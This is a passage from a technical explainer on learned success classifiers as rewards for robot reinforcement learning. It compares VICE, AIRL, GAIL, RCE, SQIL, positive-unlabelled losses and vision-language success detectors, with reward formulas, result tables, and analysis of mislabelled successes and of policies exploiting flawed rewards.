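VICE's formula thus removes the policy's action probabilities from f, but f still depends on how often the policy visits each state. For a given action at G, f falls by log 9, or about 2.2, as the policy's time there rises from 10% to 90%. The plain classifier's log-odds fell by the same amount.

In Singh and colleagues' off-policy version, f depends only on the image and is the reward. The actions added to the success photographs come from the current policy, so they don't indicate whether an image is a success example. If the negatives also come from the current policy, the loss is lowest when D's average over the policy's actions in a state equals the original formula, p₊(s)/(p₊(s) + d_π(s)).

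AIRL has a stronger guarantee under stricter conditions. Fu, Luo and Levine split f into a reward g(s) and a second term that accounts for progress towards later rewards. They proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are sufficiently connected. To test this, they learned a reward from a four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a GAIL policy transferred unchanged. The proof assumes demonstrations from an optimal expert, so it doesn't apply to photographs of a finished task.

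### Three reward formulas and the length of an episode

Besides log D and −log(1 − D), a program can use their sum, log D − log(1 − D), as AIRL and the original VICE do. The table gives the values of all three for the scores at G.

| Reward | Policy at G 10% of the time (D = 0.91) | Policy at G 90% of the time (D = 0.53) | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −0.10 | −0.64 | Never above 0 |
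| −log(1 − D) | 2.40 | 0.75 | Never below 0 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 2.30 | 0.11 | Any |

Suppose the trained robot has placed the mug and has 50 time steps left, and knocking the mug off the table would end the episode with no further reward. If the reward is log D, leaving the mug in place gives a total of −0.64 × 50 = −32, so the policy does better by knocking it off. With −log(1 − D), leaving it there gives 37. With the sum of the two, it gives only about 5, and the incentive to leave the mug in place would vanish if D fell to 0.5.

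The sum can be positive or negative, but an untrained policy's states are easy to tell from the examples, so most of them score low and earn a negative reward. A score of 0.05, for example, gives −2.94 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained on the sum therefore often learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

They also tested the formula with an untrained discriminator in the simulated Hopper task, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward and the episode ends if it falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so −log(1 − D) gave a reward of 0.69 at every step regardless of what the robot did. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything useful. The same formula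 failed completely, despite 600 demonstrations, in a test where simulated robot arms had to finish as quickly as possible.

If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the sign of the reward doesn't matter, but the shape of the formula does. Far from the goal, −log(1 − D) gives much less guidance than log D, rising by only 0.009 when D goes from 0.001 to 0.01. Near D = 1, −log(1 − D) rises much faster than log D. If a real success scores 0.9 and a false positive scores 0.999, the false positive earns 0.1 more per step under log D, 4.6 more under −log(1 − D) and 4.7 more under their sum. Under log D, a false positive can never earn over 0.11 more per step than that success, whereas the gap has no limit under the other two formulas.

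## Results on simulated and real robots

The guarantees for VICE depend on conditions that don't hold in practice, so only experiments can show whether the retraining loop works. Most of the evidence comes from two Berkeley papers, published in 2018 and 2019, and later work that used VICE or a closely related method as a baseline.

### The 2018 simulations

Fu and colleagues ran the original, on-policy VICE on three tasks. In the maze task, a point mass has to reach a goal, and the policy receives 64-by-64-pixel images of the maze from above. In the ant task, a four-legged robot has to crawl to a point 3 metres from its start, and its state consists of joint angles and coordinates. In the pusher task, an arm with seven joints has to push a cylinder to a goal, using camera images, joint angles and joint velocities.

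The two main comparisons were with the fixed classifier, trained with negatives from a random policy, and with the true reward, supplied by the simulator. The true reward was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 everywhere else. The table gives the final distance from the goal (lower is better), averaged over five runs, with the spread across runs in brackets.

| Task | Query | VICE | Fixed classifier | True reward |
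|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | ALL | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze | ANY | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | ALL | 0.64 (0.32) | 2.71 (0.75) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant | ANY | 0.62 (0.55) | 3.93 (1.56) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| Pusher | ALL | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher | ANY | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

VICE clearly beat the fixed classifier on the ant and the pusher. In the maze, the difference is smaller than the spread across runs, so it could be due to chance.

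The ant's results under ANY most strongly suggest exploitation. With the fixed classifier, the ant finished 3.93 metres from the goal on average, farther away than when it started. A randomly moving ant stays near its starting point, so the negatives probably covered only that area, and the classifier could have given high scores to any place far from the start, even in the wrong direction. The distances fit this explanation, but confirming it would require the classifier's scores where the ant ended up.

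### Why VICE could beat the true reward

On the ant and pusher tasks, policies trained with VICE also got closer to the goal than policies trained on the true reward, which VICE never had access to. The true reward is zero until the robot enters the goal region, so a policy learns nothing from it until it gets there by chance, and an ant moving its legs at random rarely crawls 3 metres. VICE's better results therefore don't mean that its classifier identified success better than the simulator did.

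The large spread in the ant's true-reward results suggests that some runs reached the goal and others didn't. For example, four runs ending 0.3 metres from the goal and one ending 3.8 metres away would give almost exactly the table's mean and spread for ANY.

The classifier's score can rise gradually as the policy nears the goal, which helps guide it there. Fu and colleagues call this a shaping effect, after reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for progress. On the pusher, they tried a hand-designed shaped reward that decreased as the block got farther from the goal and, more weakly, as the arm got farther from the block. VICE did about as well without needing the block's coordinates. In the maze, where a policy can probably find the goal by chance, the true reward did better than VICE.

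The comparison favours VICE in two ways. First, its success states showed where the goal was (for the ant, they included the coordinates), whereas a policy trained on the true reward had to discover this. Second, the true reward stops rising once the robot is inside the goal region, but the final distance keeps falling as the robot approaches the centre. The evidence is much stronger for the pusher, where the gap is several times the spread, than for the ant, where five runs are too few to rule out chance.

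### What random-policy negatives cannot show

The experiment shows that negatives from a random policy are inadequate for the ant and the pusher, but it doesn't show that the classifier has to be retrained continually. VICE differed from the baseline in where its negatives came from, in updating the classifier throughout training, and in using a formula that includes the policy's action probabilities. Any of these differences could have produced the improvement.

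A stronger baseline would be a fixed classifier trained on states from a competent policy, including near misses. If it matched VICE, the choice of negatives would explain the result, and continual retraining would be only one way to collect them. People who train fixed classifiers today, as in *PAKT*, tend to choose the negatives by hand rather than rely on random movement.

### The 2019 robot trials

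Singh and colleagues tested their off-policy version on a real robot arm, with only camera images as observations and 80 success images per task. The table gives success rates over ten trials after training.

| Task | Robot experience | Fixed classifier | Off-policy VICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 steps (about 90 minutes) | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 25,000 steps (about 4 hours) | 0% | 100% |
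| Putting a book in an empty slot | 19,000 steps (about 3 hours) | 0% | 60% |

When a person also labelled some of the robot's states during training, VICE reached a 100% success rate on all three tasks. Using the labels without VICE gave success rates of 60%, 100% and 0%.

The draping result is the clearest evidence that retraining can turn failure into success on a real robot. The task also needed a reward based on camera images. When the researchers instead rewarded the gripper for getting close to its final position, it moved there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth.

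With ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for a 60% success rate runs from about 26% to 88%, and an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. The trials seem to come from a single trained policy per method and task, so they show little about how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

The simulations in the same paper suggest that they could vary a lot. Singh and colleagues trained each method five times on three simulated tasks, starting with 10 success images per task:

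- **Pushing a mug:** off-policy VICE solved the task in all five runs. The fixed classifier and the true reward, which was again zero until success, each solved it in only some.
- **Opening a door:** VICE succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The fixed classifier and the true reward failed in nearly all.
- **Picking up a ball:** VICE's results again varied widely between runs, and the other two methods failed in most of theirs.

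If a real robot gets only one training run, a score of 0% could reflect bad luck. For example, VICE solved the pushing task in every simulated run with 10 images but failed on the real arm with 80. The simulated runs lasted at least 25,000 steps, about four times as long as the real one, so the real policy may have needed more experience. Differences in the images or in the physics of pushing could also have contributed.

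### How many success examples VICE needs

Fu and colleagues (2018) used between 500 and 10,000 success states. Singh and colleagues write that VICE usually uses around 50,000 examples for image tasks, five times the largest set Fu and colleagues used. Elsewhere in the same paper, they put the requirement at "sometimes as many as several thousand".

Neither paper varied the number of examples while keeping everything else the same, so none of these figures is a measured minimum. In the real trials, 80 images were enough for draping but perhaps not for pushing. The number needed probably depends on how much successful outcomes vary.

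### Later comparisons

Eysenbach and colleagues used VICE as a baseline for their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE). Unlike VICE, RCE trains its classifier to predict whether the robot will succeed later. The classifier learns to output 1 for success examples, and its target for a visited state depends on its own prediction for the next state. A state that leads to success can therefore score highly without being a success itself. The policy chooses the actions with the highest predicted chance of success.

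The comparison covered seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, closing a box and hammering a nail. Each method had 200 success examples and five training runs, and the policies received coordinates instead of images. RCE did best on all seven tasks. VICE and the other baselines made no progress on bin picking or hammering, although all of them could solve a simple reaching task. On three further tasks that used camera images, the baselines made some progress on the two reaching tasks but none on clearing an object off a table. RCE itself failed on image versions of the seven original tasks.

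Part of RCE's lead may come from implementation details. RCE looked up to ten steps ahead when computing its training targets, which helped substantially on two tasks. One baseline, SQIL (soft Q imitation learning), lacked this feature. SQIL has no classifier and assigns a fixed reward of 1 to success examples and 0 to everything the robot does.

Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, repeated the comparison with their own implementations. They gave all methods the longer look-ahead on the tasks taken from Eysenbach and colleagues. Across all 19 simulated tasks, SQIL almost always beat RCE, whereas RCE had done better in the earlier comparison. SQIL also beat discriminator-actor-critic, the off-policy method of Kostrikov and colleagues, which retrains a discriminator on the robot's experience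 much as off-policy VICE does.

Ablett and colleagues then had the robot practise simple skills such as reaching, grasping and lifting, each defined by its own success examples. They also penalised the critic for predicting more future reward than it predicted for the success examples. With both additions, the retrained discriminator eventually performed about as well as SQIL's fixed rewards, though it usually took longer. This suggests that the robot's main difficulty on these tasks was finding a way to succeed, which a better classifier alone would not have solved.

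Only versions with fixed rewards ran on the real arm. With 50 examples per task, the full method took about 100 minutes to learn to open a drawer and about 200 to learn to open a door, while SQIL without the additions learned neither task. The robot located the drawer or door using a printed marker, so perception was easier than in the tasks of Singh and colleagues.

The paper also helps explain why VICE beat the true reward in 2018. On two difficult tasks, inserting a block into a tight slot and unstacking blocks before stacking them, the true reward produced no successes, even when the robot practised the simple skills. Success examples with fixed rewards did much better. So even without a retrained classifier, examples can outperform a true reward that is zero until the robot succeeds, and VICE's advantage in 2018 may have come largely from having the examples.

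High scores in simulation can also be misleading. Ablett and colleagues tested their policies on versions of the door and hammer tasks that Eysenbach and colleagues had used. The policies earned high returns by hitting the door handle without grasping it and by throwing the hammer. They were exploiting flaws in the simulator, which improving the success classifier would not fix.

### What robot developers use now

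Recent systems mostly rely on classifiers trained with human-labelled failures or on large pretrained models. Few still label every state the policy visits as a failure, as VICE does.

*PAKT* is an example of the first approach. Its reward is 1 if the classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. With this threshold, a false positive can never receive a higher reward per step than a recognised success, but the reward no longer rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal. PAKT, like HIL-SERL, uses human judgement in place of VICE's automatic labels.

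The second approach uses vision-language models, which take images or video together with text. In an early version, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the Flamingo model to answer questions such as whether a robot had inserted a gear. For a simulated household, it used 546,887 recorded attempts by people and trained agents, in which human raters had marked whether and when the task succeeded. The training data here too included states reached by policies, but with human labels. The resulting detector worked better with new instructions and camera views than detectors built for each setting.

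The field has since grown quickly. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use pretrained models to judge robot behaviour, and lists learning from success examples among the approaches that came before such models. Researchers probably shifted to pretrained models partly because one model can judge many tasks from written instructions, whereas VICE needs new success examples and a new classifier for each task.

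Pretrained models can be good at recognising success in recorded attempts. *TOPReward* (2026) derives a score from the probabilities that an ordinary vision-language model assigns to possible answers, without training it on robot rewards. On 279 recorded attempts, the larger of two Qwen3-VL models scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time. Robometer, a model trained for such judgements, did so 93.0% of the time.

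But accurate detection doesn't guarantee a capable policy. When the same scores guided imitation learning on a real arm, the policy averaged 3 out of 10 at putting a toy car in a box, compared with 2 for ordinary imitation. At stacking cubes it averaged 2.33, compared with 1. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models and found that better accuracy on recorded attempts did lead to better policies, but leading general-purpose models still had large gaps across robots and scenes.

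Some groups use these models as the reward for learning on real robots. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its robot unfolded a mat with 80% success using the basic method, 90% when a person guided exploration and 100% when the robot also replayed recorded demonstrations. *SOLE-R1* (2026) takes its only reward from a model that reasons about video and measures true success separately, so exploitation can be detected. Its real-world results come from one training run per task and typically ten test episodes, so the evidence from physical robots is often as thin as it was in 2019.

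A frozen pretrained model has the same weakness as any other frozen classifier. Liang and colleagues point out that a success detector can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover, unless it can infer from the instruction that the robot handled the wrong object. False positives matter more when the model also controls training. In the *Robometer* experiments, the reward model ends an episode when it detects success. On a two-stage task, false positives from the rival model RoboReward let the policy move on to the second stage without completing the first.

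Luo and colleagues tested Robometer's own rule for ending an episode, which requires a success probability above 0.6. On their drawer task, the rule accepted 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer but only 73% of real successes. Training with the full Robometer recipe in simulation raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points.

They found a remedy that works without retraining. After each simulated attempt, the program redraws the scene with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position, and Robometer scores the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, because the new images show that drawer where it started. With this change, training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's record of task completion.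 The remedy works for one known kind of error, and it requires a way to redraw the scene.

Some current methods update the reward model during training. Liang and colleagues describe PROGRESSOR, which learns from demonstrations how far a task has progressed, then refines its estimates online. *SERL* still includes VICE as an option. Success visitation matching also retrains a discriminator, but it needs a separate test of success.

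## Real successes labelled as failures

Once a robot can put the mug on the coaster, the retraining loop adds thousands of pictures of the robot's successes to the negative set. Some papers call these mislabelled successes false negatives, but the classifier doesn't always give a mislabelled success a low score.

Bahdanau and colleagues, who developed AGILE, call this a "fundamental limitation" of the approach. As the policy improves, successes make up a growing share of the negatives, the discriminator becomes less accurate, and the policy that learns from it gets worse.

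### Why a real success can keep a good score

In theory, it is correct to label these successes as failures. Li and colleagues point out that the policy's own states are the correct negatives under the derivation behind VICE. The classifier compares how common a state is among the success examples and among the policy's states, so a success can appear in both and still score well.

When the classifier is trained on equal numbers of visited states and success examples, the optimal score is p₊(s)/(p₊(s) + d_π(s)). This is at least 1/2 as long as the policy visits the state no more often than it appears in the examples. If every example shows the same state G, the policy can't visit G more often than that, and G scores 0.5 even if the policy spends all its time there. Visited states that don't appear among the examples score 0, so the mug on the coaster would still earn the highest reward.

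The defence depends on balanced data. With ten visited states per success example, the score at G could fall to 1/11, or about 0.09. G would still rank above the failures the policy has visited, but it could rank below a look-alike that the policy hasn't visited yet. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses VICE on robots that practise without human resets, and trains the classifier on equal numbers of goal examples and stored states.

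States on the way to the goal also help, because they make successes a smaller share of the states the policy visits. If an episode takes 50 steps and ends as soon as the task is done, a policy that always succeeds spends only 2% of its time at G, so the optimal score there is 0.98.

*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) offers the more practical defence that an agent behaves sub-optimally for almost all of its training, so its behaviour can serve as a negative signal. This is reasonable early in training, but it doesn't apply to a robot that keeps training after it has mostly mastered the task.

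### When the policy prefers a rare kind of success

The guarantee of 1/2 fails when the policy reaches one kind of success more often than the examples show it. Suppose 90% of the success photographs show the mug with its handle to the left (G1) and 10% show it with the handle to the right (G2). Both are equally good, but the arm finds G2 easier. The policy spends 90% of its time at G2 and 10% at G1. The optimal scores are then

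G1: 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

G2: 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1

With log D as the reward, G1 gets −0.11 per step and G2 gets −2.30, even though the task is done in both. If the policy can learn to reach G1 more often, it will move towards the proportions in the photographs, and both scores will approach 0.5. This wastes training time but does little other harm. The problem is worse if the policy can't reach G1. Any unvisited look-alike that happens to score 0.3 then gets a higher reward than G2, so the policy can increase its reward by abandoning the task.

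Having a person confirm successes solves only part of the problem. In VICE-RAQ, the full method of Singh and colleagues (RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries), the algorithm adds a state that the person confirms as a success to the positives but doesn't delete it from the replay buffer, which supplies the negatives. The same image can therefore appear with both labels.

The conflicting labels hardly matter for that one image. In the mug-pushing task, it would be one of about 81 positives and one of up to 6,200 stored states, so its optimal score would be about 0.99. Unconfirmed successes are a larger problem, because the robot asked about only one image in every 250 time steps, and any successes among the other 249 stayed only in the negative set.

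Queries can still help by changing the mix of positives. Suppose 72 of 80 photographs show G1 and 8 show G2, and the person confirms 40 states at G2. G2 then makes up 48 of 120 positives, and its optimal score rises from 0.10 to 0.31. However, the robot always asks about the highest-scoring state since its last query. If it still sometimes reaches G1, it will tend to ask about G1 instead of G2. VICE-RAQ still succeeded in all ten trials on each of the three real tasks, so the remaining mislabelling did not stop it from succeeding there.

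### How much damage mislabelling does

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) directly measured the damage done by labelling successes as failures. They used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions and sees a seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. In the GoToLocal task, the agent must go to a named object, such as a yellow key. In PickupLoc, the instruction also describes where the object is. In PutNextLocal, the agent must put one object next to another.

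Their baseline was a version of GAIL whose discriminator reads the instruction and the whole episode, and rewards the policy only at the end. They compared it with a version that used what they call oracle filtering. The oracle is the game's record of whether an episode succeeded. They used it only to remove successful episodes from the discriminator's negatives, never to reward the policy.

The table gives success rates with the smallest set of demonstrations, in per cent, averaged over three runs. That set had roughly 2,000 demonstrations for GoToLocal and 3,900 for PutNextLocal, which is 1/64 of the number an agent needed to solve each task by copying the demonstrated actions directly.

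| Method | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 67.3 | 65.2 | 26.8 |
| GAIL | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5 | 98.2 | 66.7 |
| Wrong instructions and finish detector | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |

On GoToLocal, GAIL did worse than direct copying until the successes were filtered out of its negative set, and then it solved the task almost perfectly. Filtering also raised success from 78.5% to 99.7% in a test with only one instruction, to go to a red ball, so the problem doesn't depend on having many instructions.

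The damage was much smaller with the full sets of demonstrations, where filtering added only 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points. A discriminator trained on few demonstrations can probably memorise them more easily and then reject a successful episode because of an irrelevant detail. Success classifiers usually have few examples, so the results for the smallest sets are more relevant.

The effect is probably smaller in VICE, though. The BabyAI discriminator classifies whole episodes, so if the agent succeeds 95% of the time, 95% of the recent negatives are mislabelled. VICE classifies single states, so its negatives also include states on the way to the goal, and a smaller share of them are real successes.

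### Pairing episodes with wrong instructions

Oracle filtering is only a diagnostic tool, because an engineer who had an oracle could use it as the reward. Żołna and colleagues also developed a substitute that doesn't need an oracle, shown in the last row of the table. It replaces the instruction for each of the agent's episodes with another one chosen at random. For example, an episode in which the agent went to the yellow key might become a negative example for "go to the green ball". The episode is very likely to be a failure for the new instruction even if it was a success for the original one.

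This creates two new weaknesses. The discriminator no longer sees the agent's episodes with the instructions the agent was following, so the agent may find and exploit its errors. Some wrong pairs are also too easy to spot. If the instruction names an object that isn't in the room, the discriminator can reject the pair without looking at what the agent did.

To counter this, the researchers trained a second discriminator to tell complete demonstrations from ones cut short, and averaged the two rewards. Its negatives cannot be mislabelled successes, because the program creates them by stopping demonstrations before the end. On PutNextLocal with the smallest set, wrong instructions alone gave 91.4% success, and adding the second discriminator raised this to 98.2%. Oracle filtering reached only 66.7%, so mislabelled successes were not the only thing limiting GAIL on that task.

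Another variant paired only the demonstrations with wrong instructions and left the agent's episodes out of the discriminator's training. On PutNextLocal with the full set of demonstrations, it succeeded 53.1% of the time, against 94.9% for ordinary GAIL. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the agent exploited the discriminator. That would fit the reason for retraining, since a classifier never trained on the policy's states can't learn from its mistakes on them. But the same variant reached 97.9% with an eighth of the demonstrations, so one or two failed runs could account for much of the drop.

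Wrong instructions can be used only with a policy that can pursue several goals. If a robot only puts one mug on one coaster, there is no other instruction to swap in, although an engineer could add more tasks. The researchers did this for the red-ball test by training on GoToLocal, and the agent succeeded 98.9% of the time.

### Treating the policy's states as a mixture

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, correct the loss function and leave the data unchanged. Their method comes from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on known positives and unlabelled items that may be positive or negative. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), which applies the same technique to stored data, notes that treating every unlabelled item as negative wrongly penalises the positives among them.

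Let η be the share of the policy's states that are real successes, known as the class prior. If someone had labelled every state correctly, the loss would be

η · E₊[−log D] + (1 − η) · E_fail[−log(1 − D)]

Here E₊ averages over successes and E_fail over failures. Nobody has a set of known failures, so the program can't compute the second term. But the policy's states are a mixture of successes and failures in the proportions η and 1 − η, so their average, E_π, satisfies

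E_π[−log(1 − D)] = η · E₊[−log(1 − D)] + (1 − η) · E_fail[−log(1 − D)]

Moving the success term to the other side gives the missing quantity:

(1 − η) · E_fail[−log(1 − D)] = E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η · E₊[−log(1 − D)]

The corrected loss is therefore

η · E₊[−log D] + E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η · E₊[−log(1 − D)]

The program can compute every term, using the success examples for E₊. In effect, it penalises high scores on the policy's states, then subtracts the part of the penalty that should have come from real successes.

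If the classifier can fit each state separately, setting the derivative to zero gives an optimal score of η · p₊(s)/d_π(s), capped at 1. This is Bayes' rule for the probability of success. The table compares it with the ordinary score.

| State | Policy's time there | True η | Ordinary score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, the only kind of success | 10% | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| G, the only kind of success | 90% | 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 |
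| G1, shown in 90% of examples | 10% | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| G2, shown in 10% of examples | 90% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

With the right η, the score at G no longer falls as the policy improves. But G2 gains almost nothing, because the derivation uses the examples in place of the policy's successes. This assumes that the policy reaches different kinds of success in the same proportions as in the examples, which is false in the G1 and G2 case.

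RCE, Eysenbach and colleagues' method for predicting future success, arrives at a similar ratio without changing any labels. It trains a classifier to distinguish states that lead to success from ordinary states rather than failures, and weights the first group by the overall probability of success. It then takes the classifier's odds as the probability of success. If success is certain from a state, the odds are 1, so the classifier's correct output is 0.5.

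### The non-negative version

The corrected loss has a flaw when the classifier is a large neural network. The last two terms together estimate a loss on failures, which can't be negative. But the network can push the estimate far below zero by memorising the success examples and scoring them extremely close to 1, which makes the refund enormous. Xu and Denil therefore use a version with a floor, which other researchers had developed for large networks:

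η · E₊[−log D] + max(−β, E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η · E₊[−log(1 − D)])

The small constant β ≥ 0 allows for noise in random batches. When the estimate falls below −β, their algorithm takes a training step that raises it again. (The paper also writes this loss out for the logistic case, where it seems to swap the examples and the policy's states in the second part. The formula above follows the general version.)

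The floor applies to the whole batch, so it can protect a false positive along with the real successes. Suppose the policy has never succeeded and spends half its time at a look-alike. The classifier gives 0.9 to the look-alike and the success examples, and 0.05 to everything else. If η is 0.5, the estimated loss on failures is 1.18 − 1.15 = 0.03, so training puts almost no pressure on the classifier to lower the look-alike's score. The look-alikes can fill the share of the batch that η assigns to successes. If η is 0.1, the estimated loss is 0.95, and the pressure to lower the score remains.

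### Results on lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated robot arm with two tasks, lifting a banana-shaped object and stacking a red cube on a blue one. The discriminator received camera images, while the policy received coordinates. The positives were all the states in 50 expert demonstrations for lifting and 200 for stacking, so "success" meant any state from a successful run. Each result is an average over five training runs.

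On lifting, ordinary GAIL failed to learn. GAIL with heavily altered training images (random crops, flips and colour changes) did learn, but the non-negative method learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, the discriminator in GAIL with altered images began to overfit after about 10 million time steps. The non-negative method did much better, though it didn't match the expert. On an easier walking task, all the methods came close to the expert.

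The researchers also used the technique on frozen reward models they had trained on states with known rewards. A discriminator learned which states resembled the reward model's training data, and the policy earned the predicted reward only where the discriminator's score exceeded 0.5. With the frozen model alone, the lifting policy dropped the object and kept earning reward because the gripper was out of the camera's view. The stacking policy learned to hide all the objects from the camera. The non-negative discriminator withheld the reward in both cases.

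With this safeguard, the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward, and the stacking policy also reached optimal performance. A discriminator that treated all the policy's states as negatives worked at first, but the policy's performance later declined on both tasks. Both discriminators were trained on the policy's states and differed only in whether the loss allowed some of those states to be good.

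Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran an independent and much larger test in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks and compared the positive-unlabelled loss with six other ways of restraining the discriminator. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, worked best overall, but the positive-unlabelled loss beat it on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. So the correction is useful, but the large gains on lifting and stacking don't carry over to every task.

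### Choosing η while the policy improves

Xu and Denil chose η by trial and error. On lifting, a low value made the discriminator classify nearly everything as failure, and a high value made it classify nearly everything as success. At η = 0.5, the discriminator correctly classified both expert demonstrations and failed runs that it had not trained on, and the policy also performed best. Orsini and colleagues found that 0.7 worked well on most of their tasks.

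By the end of training with η = 0.5, the discriminator classified about half of the stored policy states as successes. That is weak evidence that half of them really were, because the loss pushes the discriminator towards the share the engineer chose. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the loss does not determine which states make up that share. This depends on which states look similar to successes in the network's features, so failures that closely resemble successes can be included.

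The true η also changes during training. It starts near zero, when the policy almost always fails, and should rise as the policy improves. A fixed value of 0.5 is therefore too high at first, when it can protect false positives, and may be too low later, when it penalises real successes. Xu and Denil kept η fixed and left the problem open, suggesting a planned schedule or a running estimate. Estimating η is hard without an independent way to recognise success, and an engineer who had one would have less need for the correction.

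The problem is easier when the data don't change. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) learns from a fixed collection that mixes useful and useless behaviour. It trains one discriminator to find states that can safely be treated as negatives, then uses those states as the negatives for training a second discriminator. Its results were not sensitive to η, but this finding may not apply to a retraining loop, which adds new states every round.

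The correction also assumes that the positives are good. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) points out that, with this correction, the agent still imitates every demonstration equally, even the poor ones. Its own method reverses the roles and treats the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture.

### Leaving out the highest-scoring states

AGILE has a simpler remedy. Before each training step, it ranks the candidate negatives by the discriminator's score and discards the highest-scoring ones because they may be successes. It keeps a share ρ of the candidates, and Bahdanau and colleagues got their best results with ρ = 25%.

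The agent completed 99.5% of its grid-world tasks with this setting, and its performance stayed stable over 500 million time steps. With larger values of ρ, it learned faster at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps, which is expected if mislabelled successes accumulate as the policy improves. In preliminary experiments, keeping all the candidates prevented the discriminator from learning the reward properly.

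The drawback is that the highest-scoring states are also the most likely to be false positives. In the earlier mug example, the policy spent 50 of 100 steps at the start, 45 at the look-alike and 5 at the real success. The start scored 0.05 and the other two scored 0.95. With ρ = 25%, the program discards all 50 high-scoring states and trains only on pictures of the start, so the negatives include no pictures of the look-alike to correct its score. If ρ were above 50%, some pictures of the look-alike would remain, but some real successes probably would too.

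Bahdanau and colleagues found more false positives when ρ was not small enough, so these errors don't support their warning that too small a ρ may deprive the discriminator of its most informative negatives. During the first 20 million steps, the false-positive rate was between 20% and 50%, depending on ρ. They suggest these early errors may have helped by giving the policy an easier version of the task to start with. AGILE also learned 990 related instructions at once, so examples from other instructions may have corrected some of the discriminator's errors, which can't happen with a classifier for a single task.

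The right ρ also depends on how often the policy succeeds, so it is as hard to choose as η. An earlier method by Żołna and colleagues limits mislabelling by ending episodes that the discriminator scores highly, so the agent spends less time at the goal. As they describe it, this method also relies on the discriminator's predictions, so a convincing false positive could end an episode too.

### Recording the outcome of each run

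Several methods from 2026 avoid mislabelling successes by recording whether each episode succeeded. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* introduces one of them, success visitation matching. If the policy starts to succeed at G2, its successful episodes make G2 more common among the positives instead of lowering G2's score.

Its reward is the recorded outcome plus the logarithm of the ratio of how common a state-action pair is in successful episodes to how common it is in failed ones. A step equally common in both, such as reaching for the mug, adds nothing. The program limits how large the logarithm can get. In an environment with deterministic transitions, any policy that maximises this reward provably also maximises the success rate. The proof relies on the fact that an action that once led to success from a state can do so again. When this reward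 was used to improve a large pretrained robot policy, training converged roughly twice as fast as with the outcome alone.

*DiVeR* (2026) trains a discriminator on the same contrast between successful and failed runs, but gives more weight to the states where choosing the right action matters most.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict whether a run will eventually succeed. The model learns from the recorded outcome at the last step and, at each earlier step, from the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes for the next step. As in VICE, the model is retrained on new runs as the policy changes, but successful runs stay labelled as successes.

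On real robots, this raised overall success rates by 20% to 26% over the initial policy. In conditions unlike those in training, the retrained model outperformed a fixed version of the same model by 15% to 20%. This suggests updating a reward model on the policy's own behaviour is worthwhile even when mislabelling isn't an issue.

All three methods depend on an accurate record of success. If that record comes from a learned success detector instead of a person or a sensor, the detector's false positives become positive training examples. Retraining then raises the score of a state that only looks like success each time the policy visits it, whereas VICE would have lowered it.

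## Rewards that vanish or follow irrelevant features

Mislabelled successes make the success examples and the policy's states harder to tell apart, but a classifier can also separate them too well. It may score every state the policy visits near zero, so the policy can't learn from the reward which states are better. Or it may rely on lighting, background or camera artefacts, which show where an image came from but not whether the task is done.

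### Why perfect separation is easy

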